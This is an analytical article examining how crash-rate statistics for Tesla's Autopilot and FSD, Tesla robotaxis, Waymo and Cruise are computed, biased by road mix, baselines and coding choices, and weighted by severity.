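*NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (Quality Control Systems Corp., 2019) revealed the missing mileage. NHTSA had withheld the data, saying that publication could harm Tesla competitively, and the research firm sued to get them. NHTSA counted 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterward, or 1.33 and 0.81 per million miles. Tesla had supplied two odometer readings for each car, the last before installation and the first after it, but many were missing or far apart.

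| Mileage record | Cars | Crashes and miles before | Crashes and miles after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical readings | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million |
| Two readings with a gap | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
| Later reading only | 14,260 | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million |

In the bottom two rows, NHTSA counted 18 crashes but no miles before installation. In the second row, it ignored about 59 million miles driven between the two readings, 2.6 times the mileage it counted before installation for those cars. Both errors inflated the crash rate before installation.

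Dropping the bottom two rows shrinks the 40% improvement to 11%. Dividing the ignored 59 million miles equally between "before" and "after" turns the improvement into a 4% increase in the crash rate. Nobody knows when within the gap each owner got Autosteer, so the equal split is only an illustration, but it shows that the improvement depended on how NHTSA treated missing data.

In the cars with exact records, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This is weak evidence that Autosteer caused crashes. A simple 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 4% to 143%. The data also leave out cars that owners wrecked and scrapped before the update, which makes the earlier rate too low. Quality Control Systems Corp. also found, oddly, that cars with more miles were less likely to have had a crash, and it did not vouch for the data.

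NHTSA was already calling its own calculation "cursory" in 2018. When the reanalysis appeared, the agency told the press it was reviewing the report "with interest", according to Autocar Professional's *Tesla safety rating labelled 'implausible' in new report*. Tesla had claimed in 2016 that Autopilot, with driver oversight, produced a statistically significant improvement in safety. Insurance data only partly supported that claim. In 2018 the Highway Loss Data Institute linked Autopilot on the Model S to 13% fewer collision claims but found no significant effect on claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

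### Autopilot's quarterly figures

In 2018, Tesla began publishing quarterly figures for the average distance between crashes, counting crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* reported that Tesla's figures for the third quarter of 2025 were one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it. The average distance was more than six times as long with Autopilot, but people used Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer.

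In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) estimated how much of Autopilot's advantage came from the roads where it was used. Tesla had published no mileage by road type, so he used data from an MIT study that recorded people driving their own cars, 25 of them Teslas. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which he treated as freeways, made up 93% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manual miles. He took the national freeway share of miles, 28%, from SHRP 2, a study that put cameras in volunteers' cars. He also used its finding that the crash rate was 2.01 times as high on other roads as on freeways.

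If the crash rate is 1 on freeways and 2.01 on other roads, Autopilot's mix of roads has an expected rate of 0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07. The national mix has an expected rate of 0.28 + 0.72 × 2.01 = 1.73. Adjusting Autopilot to the national mix multiplies its crash rate by 1.73 / 1.07, or about 1.6. The rate for manual driving barely changes because its mix was already close to the national one. The table averages the 11 quarters from July 2018 to March 2021.

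| Crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot | Manual, with active safety features | Autopilot's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Tesla published them | 27.6 | 48.7 | 43% |
| Adjusted for road type | 44.6 | 49.4 | 10% |

"Active safety features" here means aids that work while a person drives, such as automatic emergency braking. The adjusted Autopilot rate was higher than the manual rate in two of the 11 quarters.

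Goodall also adjusted for age. In a survey of Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers, and nearly half were between 55 and 74. Adjusting Tesla's crash rates to match the national mix of ages raised them by about 11%. This adjustment affects comparisons with the general public much more than the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, since Tesla owners are driving in both cases.

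The 10% figure depends heavily on the ratio of the crash rate on ordinary roads to the rate on freeways. Goodall's ratio of 2.01 comes from a wider class of crashes than Tesla counts. The ratio for SHRP 2's airbag crashes alone is 0.9, which would make Autopilot's crash rate 47% lower than the manual one, but there were only about nine such crashes. Tesla's 2025 data on its manually driven cars imply a ratio of about 3.5. Combined with the MIT mileage shares, that would make Autopilot's crash rate a third higher than the manual one, though this result is also rough because the road definitions and years don't match. Road type could therefore account for Autopilot's whole advantage, but the adjustment can't show whether Autopilot made driving safer or more dangerous.

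### Tesla's revised figures

In January 2023 Tesla replaced its past figures. It had published separate rates for manual driving with and without active safety features, and it now merged them into one category, "not using Autopilot technology". Tesla explained in footnotes that it had found double-counted crashes, events in which no airbag or other restraint had deployed, and invalid mileage records.

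*A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compared the old and new numbers. Autopilot's crash rate fell by 3.6% on average, which corrections of that kind could explain. The merged rate for manual driving is harder to explain, because it was close to the old rate without active safety features, which was much higher than the old rate with them. Automatic emergency braking switches itself on at the start of every drive, and a study of cars arriving at dealerships found 93% of such systems turned on. Nearly all manual miles should therefore have had some active safety feature, and the merged rate should have been close to the old rate with those features.

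| First quarter of 2021 | Crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| Autopilot, before revision | 23.9 |
| Autopilot, after revision | 21.6 |
| Manual with active safety features, before revision | 48.8 |
| Manual without them, before revision | 102.2 |
| All manual driving, after revision | 101.6 |

Autopilot's advantage in that quarter rose from 51% over manual driving with active safety features to 79% over the merged category, though the miles driven were the same. In eight of the 11 quarters, the merged rate was higher than both of the rates it replaced, which is impossible for a weighted average of the two.

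One active safety feature works only below 10 mph and another only above 40, so Tesla cannot have counted a mile as "with" active safety only if every feature was running, a possibility Goodall considered. Tesla may have used some other classification, or left out part of the data for cars with the features on. Goodall did not decide between these explanations, and Tesla's footnotes do not resolve the question. Until it is resolved, the manual rate in the quarterly reports is a poor baseline for Autopilot.

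### Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also handles city streets, but it is still driver assistance. Tesla's reports on it define crashes more clearly than the Autopilot reports did. A "major collision" deploys an airbag or another single-use restraint. A "minor collision" changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds without deploying any such restraint.

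Tesla attributes a crash to its driver-assistance system if the system was on at any point in the preceding five seconds. The company says this allows for the time drivers need to notice a hazard and take control. The federal Standing General Order uses 30 seconds. At 65 mph, a car covers less than 500 feet in five seconds and more than half a mile in 30. If a driver takes over in a bad situation and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. But the 30-second window includes some crashes that the system had nothing to do with. Without a count of the crashes that happen between 5 and 30 seconds after the system turns off, outsiders can't tell how much the choice of window affects the figures.

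The most detailed figures are in Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence the company compiled to seek approval in Europe. This table shows major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025. The system's figures are for cars with Tesla's newer hardware, and the figures for manual driving are for Teslas with active safety features.

| Road | Share of system's miles | Share of manual miles | System's rate | Manual rate | Ratio |
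|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 |
| Local street | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 |

Across all roads, the system had 0.20 major collisions per million miles and manual driving had 0.51, a reduction of 61%. After standardizing to the system's mix of roads, the reduction is 49%, because manual drivers would have had about 750 major collisions on those miles and the system had 382.

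The same correction has a similar effect on Tesla's European claim. EVWire, an electric-vehicle newsletter, reports that the system had 12 collisions in 102.1 million kilometers, for a headline figure of 4.1 times fewer than manually driven Teslas. Matching the split between highways and other roads lowers this to about 3.4 times. Only three of the 12 collisions happened on highways.

For selection to explain all of the remaining 49% in North America, miles driven with the system on would have to be about half as dangerous as manual miles on the same class of road. That would be a large effect, but drivers could produce part of it through their many decisions about when to use the system. Tesla says it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that these may influence when drivers turn the system on. It describes the results as associations,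 not estimates of cause and effect.

Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, adds that sun glare can shut the system off, which leaves some dangerous moments to the human. Owners who pay for the system may also be more careful or live near better roads. He estimates that lifetime use came to only about 2,200 miles per equipped car, so drivers could be very selective about when to use it. He concludes that a fair comparison might or might not find the system more dangerous than manual driving. That seems somewhat too skeptical now that Tesla has published collisions and miles by road class, but those data still cannot separate the system's effect from the driver's choices.

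### The US comparison group

Tesla's most widely quoted figures compare the system with all American drivers. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla's safety page in early 2026 listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with the system on and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, an eightfold difference.

The 660,000-mile figure comes from nearly 5 million collisions over about 3.3 trillion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). Tesla took the collisions from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed, and it counted every vehicle involved. Many cars in such crashes have no airbag deployment, and some are driven away. Tesla would count one of its own cars in the same crash as having a major collision only if a restraint deployed.

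Reuters examined how this mismatch affected an earlier Tesla claim that cars using its driver assistance went 10 times as far between crashes as the average driver. In the investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2026), a University of Michigan statistician counted only airbag crashes for both groups, and the factor fell to about three. He cautioned that this still did not mean the system was three times safer, because the comparison had other flaws, including the difference in average age between Teslas (4.1 years) and all US vehicles (12.8 years).

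Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. On its website, it defends the tow-away data as the closest federal match in severity, but concedes that its assumptions may raise or lower the US average. It correctly calls the comparison with manually driven Teslas the "most direct and statistically valid" one. Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes Tesla's February 2026 figure for manual driving with active safety features as one major collision per 2.18 million miles. Against that baseline, the factor of eight falls to 2.4, and the adjustment for road type in the 2025 data suggests that about two would be fairer.

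Splitting the US average by road type adds less information than it seems to. The federal data have no breakdown that matches Tesla's, so the company took the ratio of highway to non-highway crash rates from its own manually driven cars and applied it to the whole country. The resulting US highway figure is therefore an estimate that assumes the ratio is the same for American drivers in general as for Tesla owners.

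Some crashes may also be missing from Tesla's data, which its cars send over the air. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which the car was too badly damaged to send any. Missing reports would affect manually driven Teslas too, so they partly cancel out when Tesla compares its own cars with each other, but not when it compares them with federal data. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two senators asked whether the agency had checked Tesla's statistics. They also objected that Tesla is the only reporting company that regularly redacts the details of its crashes.

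### What happens when city driving increases

Drivers are using Tesla's system more on city streets. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, reports that non-highway driving rose from 36% of miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. Tesla's road-class data support the first figure. For cars with the newer hardware in North America, the non-highway share was 31.7% in 2024, 36.9% from January to October 2025, and 38.4% in October 2025 alone. The data end that month, so they cannot confirm the 42%, although it fits the trend.

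Such a shift worsens the average even if the system drives exactly as before. In 2025 the system had 0.118 major collisions per million highway miles and 0.340 per million on other roads:

- With 36% of miles off the highway, the average is 0.64 × 0.118 + 0.36 × 0.340 = 0.198, or one collision per 5.1 million miles.
- With 42%, it is 0.58 × 0.118 + 0.42 × 0.340 = 0.211, or one per 4.7 million.

The average crash rate rises by about 7%. A similar shift in the mix of roads hid some of the system's improvement between 2024 and 2025. Its overall rate fell by 20%, but would have fallen by 28% if the mix had stayed constant.

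Motorhead considers the recent record a real deterioration. Airbag crashes reported to NHTSA for Tesla's driver assistance rose by 186% off the highway and 160% on it in the first nine months of 2026, compared with a year earlier. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. Daily miles on Full Self-Driving also doubled, from 14 million to 29 million, between the start of the year and late April, according to Electrek. The crash rate may have risen, but showing that would require crash and mileage data for the same months, systems and types of road.

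### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis run a modified version of the same software, but the company reports them as automated driving systems, and their record should be considered separately. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars. A monitor in the front passenger seat and people watching remotely could take control. Former employees told Reuters that staff had mapped the service area and trained the software on particular streets in it. Crashes from this period, like those of other companies' test cars, reflect the performance of a supervised system in a small, well-prepared area.

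The 14 crashes behind critics' early estimates happened over about eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Tesla began removing the onboard monitors on January 22, 2026. Motorhead had counted 43 crashes in total by November, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. He puts the driverless mileage at nearly 2 million through September.

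Tesla's 24 crashes work out to about 12 per million driverless miles, more than three times the IIHS rate of 3.48 for human drivers in Austin. But the human rate covers crashes recorded by the police, and nobody has filtered Tesla's crashes to match.

Tesla's own claim is no better supported. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reported that in July 2026 Tesla's AI chief cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". Motorhead counted three crashes a month involving Tesla's driverless cars from May to July, so the claim depends on what "notable" means. The distance is also short. At Tesla's own figure for the US average, one major collision per 660,000 miles, an ordinary driver would have a 56% chance of driving 380,000 miles without a major collision.

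The two mileage figures together reverse the apparent trend. Motorhead describes a surge to nine driverless crashes in August and six in September. But if the fleet had driven about 380,000 miles by late July and nearly 2 million by the end of September, its crash rate would have fallen by more than half, from roughly 24 per million miles through late July to 9 after that. This holds only if both totals cover the same cars and the same kind of driving.

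Remote operators make it unclear whose driving the record measures. In five of the crashes, a remote operator was steering the car, and in four of those the robotaxi had already stopped or could not continue by itself, but Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Three of the five happened after January 22. Removing them from a driverless crash rate would also mean removing the miles that remote operators drove, which are not public.

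Fleet size is also an unreliable guide to mileage. In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claimed that the company had 500 robotaxis in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Reuters found that the Bay Area cars had human drivers, as their state permit required, and that Austin had only about 50 robotaxis months later. An estimate of driverless miles based on Musk's figure would be far too high and would make the crash rate look much lower than it was.

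## Differences among automated fleets, cities and software versions

Self-driving cars differ in who built them, where they drive and which software they run, so an average over all of them may not describe any of them. Suppose one company drives 9 million miles with 1 crash per million, and another drives 1 million miles with 11 per million. Together they have 20 crashes in 10 million miles, or 2 per million. If people have 4 per million, the combined rate is half the human rate, but the first company's rate is a quarter of the human rate and the second's is almost three times as high as the human rate. If the second company grows until it drives as many miles as the first, the average triples to 6, even though neither company's own crash rate has changed.

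### Waymo's record city by city

The 68% reduction that IIHS found for Waymo is an average over four regions. The table uses the counts that Teoh and colleagues published for each region, with rates per million miles.

| Region | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo's rate against humans | Injury crashes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 82% lower |
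| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 78% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 76% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | No Waymo injury crashes |

These results could differ because of chance, because the human baseline is lower in some places, or because Waymo's cars drive better in some cities than in others.

Chance alone could explain the Austin result. Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two crashes, while human drivers would have had 1.9 over that distance. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, or from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate. With one crash instead of two, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

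Later data from Austin are much more favorable. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in the city with 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, 84% below the human baseline of 3.25. That is 11 crashes where people would have had about 68. The baseline allows for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. Against the lower human injury rate that IIHS used for Austin, 1.44, the reduction would still be about 64%.

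The gap between San Francisco and Phoenix is very unlikely to be due to chance. If Waymo's true advantage over human drivers were the same in both cities, a gap that large would appear less than once in 1,000 times. Most of the gap comes from the human baseline, since the recorded human rate in San Francisco was only about half the rate in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate was 1.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, a difference that could easily be chance.

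San Francisco's police data lack many property-damage crashes, which lowers the recorded human crash rate there. The data cover injury crashes better, and for those Waymo's advantage is nearly the same in all three larger regions. This suggests that missing reports explain much of Waymo's weak result in San Francisco, although the injury figures are based on only 14 Waymo crashes, too few to rule out a real difference between regions.

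Waymo's own figures put the cities in a different order. San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90%, followed by Atlanta, Austin, Phoenix (71%) and Los Angeles (65%). Waymo's crash rate varies fairly little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. If its true rate were identical in all five cities, a spread that wide would appear by chance about one time in five. The human baselines vary much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so ranking cities by percentage reduction mostly ranks their human baselines. Waymo may still drive better in San Francisco, because keeping the same crash rate on more dangerous streets takes more skill, but that depends on how much of the 6.71 reflects danger rather than the way the baseline was built.

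### Cruise against Waymo

Cruise ran driverless cars in some of the same cities as Waymo until October 2023. It stopped after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars and 64 involving Waymo's.

| Share of each company's crashes | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| In San Francisco | 78% | 39% |
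| In 2023 | 93% | 25% |
| On roads with limits of 25 mph or less | 88% | 48% |
| Front-to-rear | 17% | 30% |
| T-bone | 29% | 17% |
| Backing | 12% | 2% |
| Automated car was or may have been the main contributor | 22% | 16% |

The first three rows mostly reflect where and when each company operated. The rows on crash types show shares of each company's crashes, so Cruise's worse figures there don't necessarily mean it had those crashes at a higher rate. A company whose cars are seldom hit from behind will have a larger share of every other kind of crash, even if it has few crashes in total.

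Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate its crash rate. In San Francisco in 2023, Waymo had 6 crashes in 2.46 million miles, or 2.44 per million. Cruise had 32 crashes in the city, at least 29 of them in 2023. To match Waymo's rate, Cruise would have had to drive about 12 to 13 million driverless miles there that year, roughly five times Waymo's total. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only six Waymo crashes, and without Cruise's actual mileage it is unknown whether its rate was higher or lower than Waymo's.

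### The "no operator" coding trap

Researchers can't reliably pick out driverless crashes in the federal data using the report form's field for the type of driver or operator, because companies fill it in differently. Jang found that selecting "None" in this field returns 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024, 455 of them Waymo's. Cruise never used "None". It entered a code for a remote operator for its driverless cars, apparently because its staff could help them from a distance. Waymo also has staff who help its cars remotely, but it enters "None".

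A study that used only the code "None" could therefore seem to cover driverless cars in general when its data came from a single company. Jang's broader definition accepts either code and selects 576 crashes, 121 of them from companies other than Waymo. However, the remote code covers both staff who advise the car and staff who steer it, and a crash with a person steering is arguably a crash by a human driver. Jang therefore reports results under both definitions.

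The codes can also create a false finding that remote operation leads to worse crashes. In the IIHS data, 17% of crashes coded "None" were serious enough that a reasonable person would or might have called the police, compared with 37% of those coded as having only a remote operator or assistant. But every crash in the "None" group was Waymo's and every crash in the remote group was Cruise's, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of remote operation from other differences between the companies.

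Duplicate reports can also distort comparisons between companies. General Motors, Cruise's owner, filed a second report for every Cruise crash because the federal order named both companies. Waymo's contractor Transdev also filed duplicates, but only for crashes with its test drivers aboard. An analyst who failed to merge the duplicates would therefore double Cruise's count of driverless crashes but not change Waymo's.

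### Why supervised testing does not predict driverless crashes

Companies test their systems with a trained driver at the wheel before running them without one, so a new fleet usually has far more supervised miles than driverless ones. The supervised record can make the system look safer than it is, because the test driver prevents some of its crashes.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020), written by Waymo researchers, estimated how often the company's cars would have been in a collision if test drivers had not taken over. It covered 6.1 million miles driven in the Phoenix area in 2019 with test drivers aboard. For each takeover, the researchers simulated what the software would have done in the next few seconds. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded path, they also modeled how that person would have braked or swerved. In the simulations,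 more than 99.9% of the takeover situations ended without contact.

The supervised cars had 19 actual contacts, including very light ones, or 3.1 per million miles. Simulation added 27 that the test drivers had probably prevented, which raised the rate to 7.5 per million miles.

The prevented collisions were also of a more dangerous kind. Schwall and colleagues counted two actual contacts as simulated because they would have been worse without the driver's intervention. By that count, 14 of the 16 rear-end collisions were actual, but 14 of the 15 angled collisions, in which vehicles cross or turn into each other's paths, were simulated. Angled collisions account for about a quarter of fatal crashes on comparable American roads, and rear-end collisions for 5%. The record of actual collisions alone would mostly show other drivers hitting the automated car from behind.

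The simulations are informative but cannot replace driverless data. They depend on Waymo's own model of how other people react, and a slightly slower reaction can turn a near miss into a crash. The researchers also could not check the simulations against driverless driving, because Waymo had only 65,000 driverless miles by September 2020, with one collision. That is a rate of 15 collisions per million miles, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 86.

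### Old and new software in the same average

Human drivers change slowly, but a company can replace the software in all its cars within days, so a crash rate over several years mixes different versions of the system. Three of Waymo's recall notices document version changes during the IIHS study period. The recalls covered software released before December 20, 2023 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, 2024), before May 29, 2024 (*Report 24E-049*, 2024), and before November 7, 2024 (*Report 25E-034*, 2025).

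Waymo's crash rate fell by 38% in Phoenix and 42% in San Francisco between 2023 and 2024. Better software may be the reason, but Waymo also changed where it drove, and chance alone would produce drops this large in both cities about one time in ten. Since 80% of the miles in the IIHS study come from 2024, its average mostly reflects that year's software.

Waymo justifies pooling all its miles by arguing that smaller groups give less certain results and that recent driving makes up most of the total. Both points are correct, and pooling works for measuring how the fleet has done so far, but it is a poor way to detect a bad update. If a new release doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes for 10 million miles, adding those miles to the 271 million driven through June 2026 would lower the reported reduction in injury crashes only from 82.1% to 81.5%.

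Waiting for matching human data makes the comparison even more out of date. Jang's human crash data ended in 2024, so only 828 of the study's 2,450 automated crashes could be compared with human crashes from the same years, and the rest were more recent.

An update can also make a system worse. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and the software then wrongly classified some cars as blocking the bus. The fault affected all 3,067 vehicles with the software. Police issued 12 citations before Waymo finished installing a fix on November 17. No car hit anyone, so a crash rate would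 not have revealed the problem.

### New cities and new companies

Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo operated in 15 American cities by November 2026. Waymo has published crash comparisons for only five, none of which gets much snow.

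Waymo's injury-crash rate was at least 65% below the human baseline in all five cities, which gives some reason for optimism about other cities. If Waymo's rate stays near 0.67 per million miles in a sixth city, the reduction would be about 90% if the human baseline there matches San Francisco's and about 66% if it matches Phoenix's. But a new city can also have conditions that the software handles badly, and results from elsewhere cannot rule that out.

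According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated the software and returned to freeways on June 25.

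The update did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. California banned Waymo from its freeways two days later, and the company suspended freeway trips elsewhere. It then issued another recall, apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, before a final fix was ready. The 11 incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo's good record on city streets provided no evidence of how its vehicles would handle closed freeway lanes.

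A safety record is harder to apply to another company's system than to the same system in another city, because the sensors, software, maps and remote staff may all be different. Waymo's record shows that a low crash rate is achievable, but it does not show that a competitor has achieved one.

### Faults that a whole fleet shares

It is unusual for seven human drivers to make a similar mistake on one day, because human drivers mostly err independently. Suppose 100 cars pass a badly marked lane closure. If each has a human driver with an independent 2% chance of entering it, about two cars will enter, and seven or more will do so at fewer than one closure in 200. If all 100 cars instead run the same software, which misreads 2% of such closures, the same ones in every car, the average is still two cars per closure. But all 100 cars enter at two closures out of 100, and none enter at the rest.

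Real cars fall between these extremes, because each one approaches the cones in slightly different traffic and from a different angle. Human drivers are not fully independent either, since ice or a confusing sign can affect many of them at once. But a single software update can introduce a new fault into Waymo's entire fleet, which can't happen with human drivers.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when a fleet's vehicles share faults, because the fleet can drive many millions of miles before it meets the conditions that expose a fault. Standard confidence intervals for crash rates also treat crashes as independent, so they understate the uncertainty if crashes come in clusters. The recall reports so far describe clusters of dangerous behavior rather than clusters of crashes, so this has probably not distorted Waymo's published rates much.

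Shared software also lets a company correct every car at once. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the company restricted all 3,791 affected vehicles that day, keeping them away from places and weather where they might encounter a flooded high-speed road. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

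## Whether different kinds of crash can be added together

A crash rate counts a scraped bumper and a struck pedestrian equally, so an automated system can crash less often than people and still do more harm. Suppose that over the same number of miles, human drivers have 90 minor crashes and 10 serious ones, while the system has 40 minor and 12 serious. The system has 48% fewer crashes (52 against 100). But if a serious crash does as much harm as 50 minor ones, the human drivers' crashes do as much harm as 90 + 10 × 50 = 590 minor crashes, and the system's do as much as 40 + 12 × 50 = 640, about 8% more.

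### How the answer depends on the weight

| Minor crashes that equal one serious crash | Human harm | System's harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 52 | 48% less |
| 11 | 200 | 172 | 14% less |
| 25 | 340 | 340 | None |
| 50 | 590 | 640 | 8% more |
| 542 | 5,510 | 6,544 | 19% more |

The system prevents 50 minor crashes and adds 2 serious ones, so it does as much harm as people if one serious crash counts as much as 50 / 2 = 25 minor ones. Above this break-even weight, the system does more harm than people. The difference approaches 20% as the weight increases, because the system has 20% more serious crashes.

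In general, the harm ratio is an average of the rate ratios for the separate crash types:

harm ratio = Σ (type's share of all human harm × type's rate ratio)

Here the rate ratio is 0.44 for minor crashes and 1.2 for serious ones, and the combined ratio falls between those two numbers, depending on how the crashes are weighted. If a system is better than people on every type of crash, it is better overall whatever the weights. The weights matter most when the system is better than people on some types and worse on others.

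The weights of 11 and 542 come from the *Highway Safety Manual* (2010), which American road engineers use to rank dangerous sites. One of its sample calculations uses costs of $4,008,900 for a fatal crash, $82,600 for an injury crash and $7,400 for a crash with only property damage. Dividing by the property-damage cost gives an injury crash a weight of 11 and a fatal crash a weight of 542. The system in the example is therefore better than people if "serious" means an average injury crash and worse if it means a fatal crash.

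The US Department of Transportation instead values a minor injury at 0.003 of a death, a serious one at 0.105 and a critical one at 0.593. A death then counts as much as about 330 minor injuries or nearly 10 serious ones.

Crash costs also depend on what the analyst includes. Blincoe and colleagues estimated that American crashes in 2019 cost $340 billion in medical bills, lost work, property damage and other economic losses. Adding a value for lost life and quality of life raised the total to almost $1.4 trillion. Almost all of the added amount comes from injuries and deaths, so including it gives them much more weight relative to crashes that only damage property.

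Applying the manual's weights to the severity counts that Teoh and colleagues published, excluding crashes of unknown severity, lowers Waymo's ratio from 0.32 to about 0.13. The ratio falls because Waymo's advantage is larger for injury crashes than for crashes without injury, and because Waymo had no fatal crashes. At the human rate, it would have had only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. A single fatal crash would have raised the weighted ratio to 0.48. With realistic weights, the result depends on the rarest crashes, which is a good reason to publish the rates by severity alongside any weighted total.

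### A type's share and its rate

People often describe a safety record by the mix of crashes in it, as in "half of its injury crashes are rear-end collisions". This sounds like a weakness but may be a sign of improvement elsewhere. The two measures are related as follows:

share ratio = type's rate ratio ÷ overall rate ratio

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, 48% fewer than the 169 expected from the human baseline over the same miles. Total injury crashes were much further below the baseline, at about 183 compared with about 1,024 expected. Front-to-rear crashes therefore make up a larger share of Waymo's injury crashes (48%) than of those in the human baseline (16.5%), even though Waymo's rate of front-to-rear crashes is lower.

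A type of crash can also make up a smaller share of a system's crashes even when its rate is higher. If a system had twice the overall crash rate of human drivers and 1.5 times their left-turn crash rate, the share of its crashes that involved left turns would be a quarter lower than theirs.

### The evidence by crash type

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo's researchers, divides crashes into eleven types and covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer of these crashes with an injury than its human baseline (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment. It also had statistically significant reductions in injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists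 and single vehicles, and no statistically significant increase in any type.

Waymo has since extended the same breakdown to 271.3 million miles.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
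| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary (following an earlier crash) | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 55 expected and 19 actual injury crashes of other types, including head-on collisions. Nine head-on crashes set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected, but that difference could easily be chance. Intersection crashes account for almost half of the overall reduction, so the headline figure of 82% would be smaller where people seldom crash at intersections.

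IIHS used a different human baseline and counted all police-reportable crashes, with or without injury.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car hits another from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another car hits Waymo's from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
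| Head-on | 3 | 0.45 | 0.14 to 1.38 |
| Only one motor vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

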